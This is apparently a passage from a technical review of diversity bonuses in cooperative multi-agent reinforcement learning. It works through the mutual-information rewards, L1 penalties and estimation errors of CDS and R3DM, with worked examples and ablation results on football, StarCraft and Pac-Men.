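All agents share the function Q^S, and each agent i also has its own function Q_i^I. The agents use the same two layers to encode their histories. The network then branches into one shared output layer and one extra layer for each agent. CDS does not give the network the agents' indices, so agents with identical histories can differ only through these extra layers.

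Adding 5 to Q^S and subtracting 5 from every Q_i^I would leave all the action values unchanged, so the formula alone does not determine the split between shared and individual parts. CDS chooses a split using an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the individual parts. This favours a shared value that fits most agents, with individual corrections for a few. If shooting is worth 1 to each of two players and 4 to a third, the penalty is smallest with a shared value of 1 and individual parts of 0, 0 and 3, whose absolute values add up to 3. A shared value of 2, the average, would need individual parts of −1, −1 and 2, whose absolute values add up to 4.

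It also removes small exceptions. If the best value for one agent exceeds the shared value by d, and training minimises the squared error plus λ times the absolute individual part, the individual part becomes d − λ/2 when d is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, the setting used for football and StarCraft, a difference of 0.03 disappears and a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.95. CDS applies its squared error to the team value, so the threshold depends on how QPLEX combines the agents' values, but the principle is the same.

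The threshold applies to the size of a difference, whatever caused it. The training target contains both the task's reward and the bonus, so the penalty cannot separate a difference that helps the team from one that only earns the bonus. With suitable values of β and λ, it can suppress the effects of a small bonus while leaving larger differences that come from the task mostly intact.

*Novelty-Guided Data Reuse for Efficient and Diversified Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) borrows the split from CDS. When it gives one agent extra training, it updates only that agent's own layer. Similarly, in the simplest version of HyperMARL, Tessera and colleagues divide the weights themselves into a common part and a part for each agent, without a diversity bonus or penalty. They object that earlier remedies, including intrinsic rewards, often alter the learning objective.

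### A test of "only when necessary"

A game with one step shows how the objective changes. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. Add a bonus of β times the exact mutual information between action and identity. Agents that always take the same action earn 1 and no bonus. Agents that always take opposite actions reveal their identities completely and earn β ln 2. Matching is better only if

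β < 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

Allowing random choices does not change this threshold. The information, divided by ln 2, never exceeds the probability that the two actions differ, so no mixed policy can do better than both always matching and never matching. As β passes 1.44, the best policy switches directly from always matching to never matching.

Changing the task's reward gives two more games:

| What the task rewards | Total if actions match | Total if actions differ | Best policy |
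|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 0.693β | Match if β < 1.44, differ if β > 1.44 |
| Either outcome equally | 1 | 1 + 0.693β | Differ for any β > 0 |
| Differing | 0 | 1 + 0.693β | Differ for any β ≥ 0 |

The bonus for differing is the same in all three games, so it doesn't depend on whether the task requires the agents to differ. If differing has no effect on the task's reward, even a tiny bonus makes the agents differ for no benefit. If the task already rewards differing, the bonus doesn't change the best policy, though it may help the agents find it. In CDS, whether the agents end up differing depends on the size of β compared with the task's reward, and on whether the L1 penalty removes the differences that the bonus creates. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) instead examines the task's reward to determine whether difference is necessary.

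Larger teams lower the threshold. If four agents must all choose the same one of four actions, choosing four different actions gives a bonus of β ln 4, which exceeds 1 once β is above 0.72. The bonus also rewards differences between agents that should do the same job. If two of the four should attack and two defend, this division gives ln 2 nats of information, half the maximum. The agents can double their bonus by also making the two attackers differ from each other and the two defenders differ from each other. *Celebrating Diversity with Subtask Specialization in Shared Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns subtasks to subgroups of agents and reports leading results on football.

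Even when β is below 1.44, the bonus can favour the worse of two imperfect policies. In the matching game, two agents that choose at random receive an average task reward of 0.5 and no bonus. With β = 1, agents that always take opposite actions receive no task reward but a bonus of 0.693, so they score higher. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) identifies this change in ranking as a general problem with diversity bonuses. It studies a single policy, such as a language model, that should produce varied answers. It proposes drawing the reward function at random and scoring a set of answers by the best one, which rewards variety when different reward functions favour different answers.

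Another way to keep the best policy unchanged is potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for changes in a score rather than for the score itself, so that these extra rewards cancel out over an episode. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses this for a language model's diversity bonus and proves that, for any constant weight, the optimal policies stay the same. In the indifferent game, such a bonus would still let the agents act alike. Yang and colleagues, who work with single robots, argue for requiring diversity only along successful paths, because a robot can otherwise get the bonus by reaching for several different wrong targets.

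In football, the intended bonus is small compared with the task reward. Li and colleagues give the team 100 for winning and −1 otherwise, at the end of the episode, and set β to 0.1. For three attackers the exact information cannot exceed ln 3, so the bonus for the whole episode would be at most 0.11, while winning and losing differ by 101. But a team that has not yet scored receives −1 whatever it tries, so even a small bonus can determine which of the policies it has tried it prefers. Once some attacks succeed, the reward for winning far outweighs the bonus. A bonus of this kind could therefore help a team discover a division of labour with little effect on the final policy. However, the bonus CDS computes is not subject to the same ceiling, so these figures describe the objective and not necessarily the training runs.

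### How Li and colleagues set the weights

Li and colleagues tried three values each for β, β1 and β2. They tuned on the exercise with three attackers for football, and on two maps, "6h_vs_8z" and "corridor", for StarCraft. They adjusted β further on the other StarCraft maps. The table lists their final settings and how CDS compared with the other methods they tested.

| Task | β | β1 | β2 | λ | CDS against the other methods |
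|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men | 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | Better |
| 6h_vs_8z (super hard) | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Better |
| corridor (super hard) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Better |
| MMM2 (super hard) | 0.07 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Better |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (super hard) | 0.03 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Better |
| 3s_vs_5z (hard) | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Similar |
| 5m_vs_6m (hard) | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Similar |
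| Football, all three scenarios | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | Better |

On "5m_vs_6m", where five marines fight six, the researchers set β by hand to a tenth of its value on "6h_vs_8z". This would make sense if marines do best by concentrating their fire and a larger bonus would interfere with that. But β does not reliably indicate how much a task needs agents to behave differently. It is lower on "3s5z_vs_3s6z", where CDS did better than the other methods, than on "3s_vs_5z", where CDS did not.

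Tuning also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues tuned CDS for each map, but they ran QMIX, QPLEX, EOI and MAVEN with their original code and settings, which had been tuned, but not individually for the maps in this study. MAVEN extends QMIX by having the whole team follow a shared random code, so that it tries different joint strategies.

### Where the agents differ in Pac-Men

In Li and colleagues' version of Pac-Men, the paths from the central room to the four outer rooms differ in length, and three of the outer rooms are out of sight at the start. Each outer room holds three dots. The team earns 1 for each dot and loses 0.1 on every step in which nobody eats one. New dots appear only after the team has cleared every room, so the agents benefit from spreading out across the rooms during the 100 steps.

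The CDS agents went to different rooms, and their team earned more reward than teams trained with the other methods. EOI and MAVEN were slower to find good strategies. *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that CDS agents kept wandering near their starting points in a different maze, so their success in the rooms may depend on the layout.

To see where the agents relied on their individual values, Li and colleagues measured how much Q_i^I varied across actions and divided this by the same measure for Q^S. A higher ratio means the individual values have more influence on the choice of action. The ratio was considerably higher in the central room and on the paths than in the outer rooms. The agents apparently used their individual values to decide which room to enter and the shared values to search for dots inside it.

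This is the paper's most direct evidence that agents differ only where it helps. They need to separate at the junction, but finding dots is the same job in every room. However, the ratio also rises when the shared values are nearly equal, as they may be at a junction where no direction suits everyone. Li and colleagues also designed the maze so that the places where agents should differ are easy to identify. They report no such map for StarCraft or football, where the L1 weight was ten times larger.

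### Football and StarCraft

The football tests cover two Football Academy exercises (one with three attackers, the other a hard counter-attack) and a full-field scenario that Li and colleagues designed. The learning agents control the attackers, and the game's built-in rules control the opponents. In the two Academy exercises, which use half the field, Li and colleagues ended the attack as a loss if the ball or an attacker went back into the attacking team's own half. They applied this change to every method.

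CDS had the highest win rate in all three scenarios. MAVEN took longer to find good strategies. Li and colleagues attribute EOI's weaker results to its lack of agent-specific networks, which makes it hard to reconcile individual behaviour with cooperation. Their plots' axes are marked up to 60% for the first scenario and 40% for the other two, so even the best teams failed in many attacks.

On StarCraft, CDS outperformed every other method on the four super hard maps, though QMIX and QPLEX, which lack the bonus, also learned reasonably well on "MMM2" and "3s5z_vs_3s6z". On the two hard maps, CDS performed about as well as the others. Li and colleagues suggest that CDS cannot help there because these battles call for purely uniform behaviour. The result shows that CDS need not hurt performance on such maps, at least after someone has reduced the bonus.

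These results are averages over five training runs, and the paper presents them as learning curves with no table of final win rates. The curves show which method was ahead and how quickly it learned, but the gains are hard to state precisely or compare with later work. The paper's experiments all combine CDS with QPLEX, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) say on their code page that the approach also helps QMIX and MAPPO, a method that learns policies directly.

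In recordings of the trained teams on "corridor", one unit runs off and draws most of the enemy after it. It dies, but in the meantime its teammates defeat the few enemies left behind, and then another unit runs off in the same way. In the counter-attack, one player draws the defenders and the goalkeeper while a teammate passes across the penalty area to a third, who shoots. In both cases it matters little which agent takes which role, as long as they don't all take the same one. An identity bonus can help by breaking the tie between the possible assignments of roles.

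### What happens when parts of CDS are missing

Li and colleagues removed parts of CDS one at a time on the counter-attack exercise and on "corridor". Four variants change the reward: one has no bonus, one sets β1 to zero, one drops the action term and one drops the observation term. The other two change the network or its training. One removes the L1 penalty, and the other removes the individual values and gives the shared network each agent's index instead.

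On the counter-attack task, every change to the bonus lowered performance noticeably. On both tasks, removing the action term hurt performance least. Most of the bonus's benefit therefore seems to come from what agents observe, which fits the earlier point that the action term doesn't directly reward choosing a distinctive action.

In these two tasks β1 is 0.5, so the observation term also rewards unpredictability, and part of the benefit could come from ordinary exploration. Setting β1 to zero tests this by removing the identity-conditioned prediction while keeping a reward for rare observations. On "corridor" this variant was among the worst, about level with QPLEX, so rewarding rare observations was not enough there. The test is imperfect because removing log q also changes the average size of the bonus, and a β that suited the full reward may not suit what remains.

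Removing the L1 penalty reduced performance sharply, to about the level of MAVEN in the counter-attack and of QPLEX on "corridor". Li and colleagues conclude that too much diversity harms cooperation. Another explanation is that without the penalty, agents learn more in their individual layers, where teammates cannot use it. They would then lose some of the benefit of sharing a network even if the bonus did not make them behave too differently. A variant with neither the penalty nor the bonus would help separate these explanations, but it is not among the six.

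The fully shared variant did worse than QPLEX alone in the counter-attack, but its results on "corridor" were acceptable. In the counter-attack, then, adding the bonus lowered performance when the network could not easily produce different behaviour. Li and colleagues take this to mean that football requires more varied policies than StarCraft does. A shared network may also produce different behaviour more easily on "corridor", because a unit that has run off observes different things from its teammates.

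## How CDS estimates the distributions in its reward

The agent's own policy is the only distribution in the CDS reward for which CDS has exact values, and CDS replaces even that one. In the main text, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound for each term, treating the distributions in the denominators as known. Their appendix explains how they estimate those distributions, and errors in these estimates push the reward up.

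### The marginal policy

The marginal policy averages the agents' policies, weighting each by the probability that this agent had the history:

p(a|τ) = Σ_id p(id|τ) π(a|τ,id).

Here π(a|τ,id) is the policy of agent id. CDS needs little computation to evaluate it for any agent at any history, because the agents encode histories with the same layers and differ only in the last layer. The distribution p(id|τ) is harder to calculate because it depends on how the whole team has behaved up to that point.

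Li and colleagues discuss three ways to obtain these weights. One is to count how often each agent has had the history and divide by the total number of visits to that history. This works in small tasks where the same histories recur. With continuous observations, almost every history occurs only once, so counting assigns a probability of 1 to the agent that had it. The marginal policy is then the same as that agent's policy, and the action term is zero.

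Another option is to train a network q(id|τ) to guess the agent from the history. Unlike counting, it can carry over what it has learned to similar histories. The simplest option is to assume that every agent is equally likely, which gives

p(a|τ) ≈ (1/n) Σ_id π(a|τ,id).

Li and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on single agents that discover skills. They admit that it fits poorly with their aim, since agents that behave differently also have different histories, which moves p(id|τ) away from 1/n. The assumption therefore becomes less accurate as CDS makes the agents' behaviour more different.

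Li and colleagues compared the learned network with the uniform assumption on "6h_vs_8z", a StarCraft map where six units face eight. The two performed similarly, but the uniform assumption had a higher average win rate and varied less between training runs. They suspect that errors in the learned network made training unstable, and they use the uniform assumption in the rest of the paper. This is weak evidence for a choice that affects every other experiment, because it comes from one map, which they also used for tuning, and win rates don't measure how close each version was to the true information.

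### Why the estimate is too high

The marginal policy is in the denominator, so replacing it with any approximation q(a|τ) gives an upper bound, which exceeds the true information by the average of KL(p(a|τ)‖q(a|τ)). Li and colleagues derive this and note that maximising the information calls for a lower bound. A high lower bound guarantees that the true information is at least as high, which an upper bound cannot do. They use the upper bound anyway because they find that "a good but not accurate approximation" still leads to satisfactory learning.

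An upper bound is appropriate when the aim is to reduce information. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) describes a method that compresses an agent's hidden state into a short message, which should retain what matters for choosing the best joint action. The method uses a learned marginal to form an upper bound on the information to be reduced, which is what the message keeps about the hidden state, and it uses a lower bound for the information to be increased, which is about the best action. CDS, however, uses an upper bound for information that the agents are trying to increase.

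Two agents that go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 illustrate the size of the error as we vary how often each has the history in question.

| Agent 1's share of visits | True probability of left | True information (nats) | Estimate with the uniform assumption (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.146 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.892 | 0.017 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.368 |

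The 90% row matches the earlier example of two agents acting twice. The uniform assumption sets the probability of left at 0.5 no matter how rarely agent 2 has this history, so the estimate stays at 0.368.

There is a limit to the overestimate. The true marginal and the assumed one mix the same policies and differ only in the weights, so they cannot be further apart than the weights are:

KL(p(a|τ)‖q(a|τ)) ≤ KL(p(id|τ)‖uniform).

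Averaged over histories, the right-hand side is I(τ;id), the information that the history already contains about the agent's identity. The estimate is therefore accurate early in an episode if agents start out indistinguishable, and can become less accurate as their histories reveal which agent is which. It is also exact when all the agents have the same policy, because a mixture of identical policies is the same for any weights. CDS thus avoids one failure of upper bounds described earlier, in which two identical agents receive a bonus for taking actions to which the denominator assigns low probability.

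### Disagreement instead of information

If the agents also count equally in the outer average, the action term becomes

(1/n) Σ_i KL(π_i ‖ (1/n) Σ_j π_j),

where π_i is agent i's policy at history τ. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' policies, a standard measure of how much several distributions disagree. It equals the mutual information only when all the agents are equally likely to have that history. An implementation might instead score each agent only on histories it has actually had, in which case the outer weights would follow the visits. In the example above, the two agents are mirror images, so both versions give 0.368.

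Only agent 1 ever reaches the history in the last row of the table, so its action there gives no new information about which agent it is. But the estimate still rewards the team, because agent 2 would have acted differently if it had reached that history.

Something like this should happen in Pac-Men once the agents have settled into separate rooms. An agent searching the left-hand room has a history that its teammates never have. The action term compares the agent's policy with the output of its teammates' individual layers for that history, although those layers have never been trained on similar histories in the task. Part of the reward then depends on how those layers extrapolate.

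The total reward also no longer has a ceiling. If the two agents go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, they collect 0.368 nats each time, or 36.8 nats in 100 steps, while the true total can't exceed 0.693. In football, with three attackers, β = 0.1 and β2 = 1, the action term can add as much as 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11 per step, which with exact information would be the maximum bonus for a whole episode. Ignoring discounting, the maximum over 100 steps is 11. Raising the chance of winning by about 11 percentage points would add the same amount to the expected reward, if the rewards for a win and a loss differ by 101. Attackers are unlikely to disagree completely at every step, so the actual figure is probably lower, but the bonus is no longer negligible next to the task's reward.

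The error may also be useful. In football, where the exact objective would probably add no reward, the Jensen–Shannon divergence still rewards agents for behaving differently. This suggests another explanation for the result on "6h_vs_8z", where the units have fixed starting positions. A good classifier would soon identify each unit from its history, and the action term would shrink towards zero. The learned network may therefore have done slightly worse because it was accurate rather than unstable. Measuring its accuracy during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

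### From ε-greedy choices to a softmax

Because ε-greedy choices hide how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, Li and colleagues replace the agent's policy π with a softmax of its Q-values, s(a|τ,id). If the marginal is exact, this gives a lower bound,

I(a;id|τ) ≥ E[log s(a|τ,id)/p(a|τ)],

which falls short of the true information by the average of KL(π‖s). The bound is tight when the softmax matches the way the agents actually behave, but nothing in CDS trains the softmax to do so. Q-values are supposed to predict future reward, and β1, which sets the sharpness of the softmax, is fixed in advance.

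Li and colleagues present their final reward as based on this bound, but it is a different quantity. The bound averages the log ratio over the actions that agents take:

Σ_a π(a|τ,id) log s(a|τ,id)/p(a|τ).

The reward averages the same log ratio over the softmax:

Σ_a s(a|τ,id) log s(a|τ,id)/p(a|τ) = KL(s‖p).

Suppose two agents prefer opposite actions out of two, are equally likely to have the history, and choose at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Half of those random choices land on the preferred action anyway, so each agent takes it with probability 0.95. The marginal is 0.5 for each action, and the true information is 0.495 nats. Now let the Q-values of the two actions differ by 1, with β1 = 1. The softmax gives the preferred action a probability of 0.731, and the log ratios are 0.380 for that action and −0.620 for the other. The bound is

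0.95 × 0.380 − 0.05 × 0.620 = 0.330,

while the reward is

0.731 × 0.380 − 0.269 × 0.620 = 0.111.

Changing the gap between the Q-values leaves the agents' behaviour as it was, but moves both of these figures.

| Gap between Q-values | True information (nats) | Lower bound (nats) | CDS action reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.330 | 0.111 |
| 2.94 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
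| 10 | 0.495 | 0.193 | 0.693 |

All three agree at a gap of 2.94, where the softmax also gives the preferred action a probability of 0.95. With a gap of 10, the softmax gives the preferred action a probability of almost 1, and the reward reaches 0.693, well above the true value. The reward is the information that the agents' actions would carry if they drew them from the softmax, which they never do. As training widens the gaps, the reward can go from far too low to too high while the agents' behaviour stays the same, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the information in their actions.

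Li and colleagues' choice can still be defended. The true lower bound falls at large gaps because agents still take the other action 5% of the time, and the softmax gives it almost no probability. At a gap of 20 the bound is −0.307, so a reward based on it would penalise agents for having strong, opposite preferences. The CDS reward never falls as the gap widens. It also works at the start of training, when ε is 1 and every action is random. The actions then carry no information, but agents whose Q-values differ by 1 in opposite directions still generate a reward of 0.111. The reward can therefore reflect a difference in preferences before it shows in behaviour.

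This works only if the marginal is an average of the same softmaxes. If the marginal were computed from the ε-greedy policies instead, two agents with identical Q-values and a gap of 1 would get a reward of 0.261 nats even though they behave identically.

The softmax also interacts with the uniform assumption, so whether CDS overstates or understates the information in the actions depends on the scale of the Q-values. If agent 1 again accounts for 90% of the visits and the ε-greedy policies are the same, the true information is 0.206 nats. With the uniform assumption, the reward is still 0.111 at a gap of 1 and rises to 0.328 at a gap of 2, passing the true value at a gap of about 1.45.

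### Predicting the next observation

For the numerator of the observation term, CDS uses the prediction network described in the previous section, here called q_1(o′|τ,a,id), and trains it by maximum likelihood. The denominator p(o′|τ,a) is unknown as well, so CDS trains another network, q_2(o′|τ,a), which has to make its prediction without the agent's index. With β1 = 1, the average reward is

E[log q_1 − log q_2] = I(o′;id|τ,a) − E[KL(p(o′|τ,a,id)‖q_1)] + E[KL(p(o′|τ,a)‖q_2)].

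Errors in q_1 lower the reward, and errors in q_2 raise it. They cancel only when they are equally large, and there is little reason to expect that they always will be. The network that uses identity, q_1, has to learn more detailed predictions, and each agent supplies only a fraction of its data. The other network, q_2, has to cover everything that any of the agents might see next. Either network can also lose accuracy on observations that the agents have stopped visiting.

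The estimated reward also depends on the shape of the predicted distribution. For continuous observations, a common choice is a normal distribution with a fixed variance and a mean given by the network. Suppose both networks use this distribution with a variance of 1. Two agents have the same history and take the same action, but agent 1's next observation is centred on d and agent 2's on −d, both with a variance of 1. The network that receives the agent's identity learns these two centres, while the other network's best prediction is 0, halfway between them. The average reward is then d²/2.

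With d = 1, the reward is 0.5 nats, compared with a true value of 0.337. With d = 3, it is 4.5 nats, although the true value cannot exceed 0.693 with two agents. More training doesn't fix this, because a distribution with one peak cannot match one with two. By d = 3 the agents are almost perfectly recognisable, so moving them further apart adds practically no information, but the reward keeps growing with the square of the distance. In effect, the agents get extra reward for seeing things that are far apart, in whatever units the observations use. In a task where they should spread out, this could be more helpful than rewarding the information itself.

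*R3DM* (2025), a later method that gives agents learned roles, also splits its reward into a part for actions and a part for predicted observations.

### Guessing the agent instead

Predicting a long list of continuous numbers is hard, so Li and colleagues also tried the classifier bound described earlier, now conditioned on the history and action. With a classifier q_3(id|o′,τ,a), it becomes

I(o′;id|τ,a) ≥ E[log q_3(id|o′,τ,a) − log p(id|τ,a)].

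They call this the backward model, and they call the version that predicts observations the forward model. Yang and colleagues call the classifier version the reverse bound.

The reward is now the rise in the log probability of the correct agent. If the history and action leave two agents equally likely, and the next observation raises the correct agent's probability to 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. If that probability was already 0.9 and does not change, the reward is zero.

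The denominator is again a source of error. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses this type of bound for the information between a single agent's sequence of actions and the state it ends up in. It takes the actions from a distribution that the algorithm controls, so the denominator is known and the result is a lower bound. In CDS, p(id|τ,a) depends on how the whole team behaves, and the algorithm doesn't set it directly. Li and colleagues therefore train another classifier, q_4(id|τ,a), and its errors push the reward up. The backward model, like the forward model, therefore has errors of both signs.

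It has two advantages in theory. Identity has no units, so rescaling the observations doesn't change the quantity being estimated. And if the classifiers are accurate, the sum of the observation rewards over an episode is at most log n on average, because each step counts only new information about identity.

### Why the harder prediction worked better

Li and colleagues found that the forward model did noticeably better than the backward one on "6h_vs_8z" with the uniform assumption in the action term. They chose the forward model for CDS even though they expected it to be harder to estimate. They guess that training two separate predictors of the next observation brings benefits like those of curiosity, which helps in tasks that need a lot of exploration.

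Curiosity here means a reward for surprise. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes the usual form, in which a model predicts the next state and the agent receives the prediction error as a bonus, so the agent seeks out situations that the model has not yet learned to predict. The term −log q_2 in the forward reward is such an error, but the reward also contains β1 log q_1, which subtracts β1 times the other network's prediction error.

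If an unfamiliar observation lowers both log probabilities by 1 nat, the reward changes by 1 − β1. It rises by 0.5 when β1 is 0.5, stays the same when β1 is 1, and falls by 1 when β1 is 2. Li and colleagues list β1 = 2 for "6h_vs_8z". If the comparison used that setting, the reward discouraged observations that lowered both log probabilities equally, whereas an ordinary curiosity reward would encourage them. It could encourage a new observation only if the log probability fell more than twice as much under q_2 as under q_1. This can happen, particularly when agents see very different things and a single prediction has to serve them all.

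Even perfect predictors would not remove this effect. When β1 differs from 1, the forward reward contains an extra (1 − β1) H(o′|τ,a,id), as the previous section showed, so the objective itself has changed. The backward reward has a similar extra term,

(1 − β1) H(id|o′,τ,a),

but it does much less damage. The uncertainty about identity is at most log n, or 1.79 nats for six agents, and it vanishes once the history identifies the agent. The uncertainty about the next observation has no such limit in general. For discrete observations and an exact denominator, a β1 above 1 at least leaves the forward reward a lower bound, though a looser one. Below 1 that guarantee is gone. For continuous observations it fails on either side of 1, because their entropy can be negative.

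β1 sets both the sharpness of the softmax and whether CDS encourages or discourages unpredictable observations, so the two cannot be tuned separately. CDS encourages unpredictable observations in football and on the StarCraft map "corridor", where β1 is 0.5, and discourages them on most of the other StarCraft maps, where β1 is 2.

At the other extreme, the CDS paper says that setting β1 = 0 leaves only the entropy of the trajectories, H(τ), to maximise. That is right for the observation term, but in the action term the softmax becomes uniform, leaving the divergence KL(uniform‖p(·|τ)). This divergence is zero if the marginal p(·|τ) is an average of the same softmaxes. If the marginal comes from any other policy, the divergence is smallest when the team's actions are spread evenly, so maximising it favours lower entropy.

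The forward model's advantage may have a simpler explanation than curiosity. On a map with fixed starting positions, the classifiers may soon learn to identify each unit from its history. Both log probabilities are then close to zero, and so is the backward reward, whatever the value of β1. The forward model can still reward the units for seeing different things. If this happened, the backward model did worse because it stopped rewarding information that was no longer new, as the exact objective would. A run with β1 = 1 would test the two explanations, since surprise shared by both networks would then cancel. Li and colleagues included that value in their tuning but give no results for it.

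## R3DM: rewarding learned roles in place of fixed identities

CDS rewards agents for behaviour that reveals their index, so two agents that should do the same job can still earn more by acting differently. R3DM, a 2025 method, replaces the index with a learned role, m. Agents in different roles still earn a reward for behaving differently, but two attackers gain nothing by differing from each other if both are already recognisable as attackers.

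Behaviour cannot carry more information about a role than the role's entropy, H(m), so the upper limit now depends on the roles in use, not the number of agents. For ten agents, the limit falls from 2.30 nats to ln 3 = 1.10 nats with three equally common roles, and to 0.95 nats if six agents hold one role and two hold each of the others. The limit is zero if all agents have the same role.

All of this holds when the role is one of a few labels. R3DM computes its rewards from a continuous vector that represents the role, so the advantages only partly carry over.

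### Earlier methods with codes and roles

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) maximises a lower bound on the information between the team's shared code and its joint trajectory. This objective does not require teammates to differ from one another. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) bases each agent's role on its current observation. In *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered a single observation too little to capture complex behaviour, so their method, ACORM, computes the role from the agent's history. R3DM adds an intrinsic reward to ACORM.

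### Linking a role to the future

*R3DM* illustrates the problem with two drones and two fires. If the drones' first observations are similar, a method that infers roles from the past gives them the same role, and both fly to the same fire. *R3DM* proposes choosing roles that also shape what an agent does next.

Let τ_t be an agent's history at step t and τ_{t+k} the same history extended by k more steps. A network compresses τ_t into an embedding e, and another turns e into the role vector z. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that

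I(τ_{t+k};m|τ_t) ≥ E[log p(z|e)/p(z)] + I(τ_{t+1:t+k};z|τ_t).

The first term on the right is the information that the role vector gives about the past. The second is the extra information it gives about the next k steps once the past is known.

The inequality doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that e depends only on the history, z only on e, and the future only on the history and z. Under these assumptions, m adds no information about the future beyond what the history provides, so the left-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is positive whenever agents with different pasts receive different role vectors. The proof avoids this conflict by also assuming that p(e|τ) ≈ p(e), which means the embedding hardly depends on the history it is supposed to summarise.

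Dropping the condition on τ_t from the left-hand side solves the problem. By the chain rule,

I(τ_{t+k};z) = I(τ_t;z) + I(τ_{t+1:t+k};z|τ_t),

so R3DM's two terms add up exactly to the information between the role vector and the whole trajectory, past and future. This is a sensible objective, although not the one in the theorem.

Another difficulty is that the paper's algorithm computes z as a fixed function of the history, although its theory allows z to be random. The history then determines z, so the second term is zero however the agents behave. ROMA has a similar problem. Its objective is the mutual information between the role and the past trajectory given the current observation, but ROMA draws the role from that observation alone, so the exact value is zero.

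Drones with identical histories therefore still have the same roles and preferred actions. Only a random action or a difference in what they see can make them behave differently. R3DM's reward can encourage them to use such a difference, but cannot create one.

### How R3DM learns roles from the past

R3DM takes its method of learning roles from ACORM. At regular intervals during training, it clusters the agents' embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Each cluster is a role, and most runs use three. R3DM then trains the role encoder with a contrastive loss, which falls when an agent's role vector scores as similar to those of agents in its own cluster and different from those of agents in other clusters.

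Theorem 4.2 relates this loss to the information about the past:

E[log p(z|e)/p(z)] ≥ log|M| − (contrastive loss).

Here |M| is the number of roles. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate never exceeds log|M|, or 1.10 nats for three roles. Several steps in the proof are approximate, and the constant log|M| is right only if all roles are equally common. With the 6–2–2 split above, a loss of zero would give an estimate of 1.10 nats, but the entropy of the roles is only 0.95 nats. This error does not affect training because log|M| is a constant. This part of the objective trains only the encoders, and the reward comes entirely from the second term, the information about the future.

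Theorem 4.3 splits that term into a sum over actions and a sum over observations, as CDS does, with the role vector in place of the agent's index:

I(τ_{t+1:t+k};z|τ_t) = Σ E[log p(a|τ,z)/p(a|τ)] + Σ E[log p(o′|τ,a,z)/p(o′|τ,a)].

### The policy reward

For the first sum, R3DM gives agent i

KL(softmax(Q(·|τ_i,z_i)) ‖ p(·|τ_i)),

and estimates the marginal policy by trying out every teammate's current role vector on agent i's history:

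p(a|τ_i) ≈ (1/n) Σ_j softmax(Q(a|τ_i,z_j)).

Suppose a drone at the starting point flies to the left-hand fire with probability 0.9 under one role and 0.1 under another. If the two drones hold different roles, the average probability is 0.5 and each drone earns 0.368 nats. If they hold the same role, the average policy equals each drone's own, so both earn nothing.

As in CDS, the softmax replaces the agents' ε-greedy policy and the reward averages over it, so this error can be positive or negative. R3DM improves on CDS by removing the weight β1 from the softmax, where it also set the sharpness.

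The error in the marginal policy raises the reward. The history determines the role, so the correct weighting would put all the weight on the agent's own role vector, and the exact information would be zero. If the reward is meant to estimate the term in Theorem 4.3, the 0.368 nats in the example are all error. They do measure how much the agent's preferences would change if it swapped roles with a random member of the team. That is close to what is needed in the drone example, and arguably more useful than the stated objective.

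The average runs over n role vectors, not |M| roles, so the policy reward for one agent at one step can reach log n. If two of four agents should attack and two should defend, and each pair shares one role vector, each agent earns at most ln 2 = 0.693. If the four vectors differ enough to make all four agents prefer different actions, each can earn ln 4 = 1.386. The contrastive loss pulls the two attackers' vectors together, but the reward still favours separating them, so R3DM weakens the pressure on every pair of agents to differ without removing it.

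### The dynamics reward

For the second sum, R3DM trains two models to predict an agent's next observation, one with the role vector as an input and one without. Both use the recurrent state-space model from Dreamer, a series of algorithms that learn to predict their environment and train on the predictions. The model summarises the history, predicts a compact code for the next observation, and decodes the code into the observation itself. The full reward scores both the code and the decoded observation, but the researchers set the weight of the code to zero to simplify tuning. They also set k to 1. What remains is

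β1 log q(o′|τ,a,z) − log p(o′|τ,a),

where q and p are now the decoders' probabilities.

As in CDS, errors in the better-informed model lower the reward, and errors in the other model raise it. Here, the better-informed model is the one that receives the role. Scoring an observation from a single sampled code also tends to underestimate its probability in both models, which lowers the reward through the first model and raises it through the second.

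With β1 = 1 and two perfect models, this reward would average zero, because the model without the role vector could infer the role from the history. In practice, the reward is positive when being given the role vector helps one network predict better than the other. The policy reward has another meaning because it involves swapping roles, but this reward involves no swapping.

When β1 is not 1, the reward includes an extra term, (1 − β1)H(o′|τ,a,z), as in CDS. On two of the maps β1 is 0.2, so this term is 0.8 times the unpredictability of the next observation.

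| Quantity | What R3DM uses | Effect of the error on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities given the role | Softmax of the Q-values | Up or down |
| Action probabilities without the role | Equal average over teammates' role vectors | Up |
| Next observation given the role | Learned model with the role vector | Down |
| Next observation without the role | Learned model without the role vector | Up |

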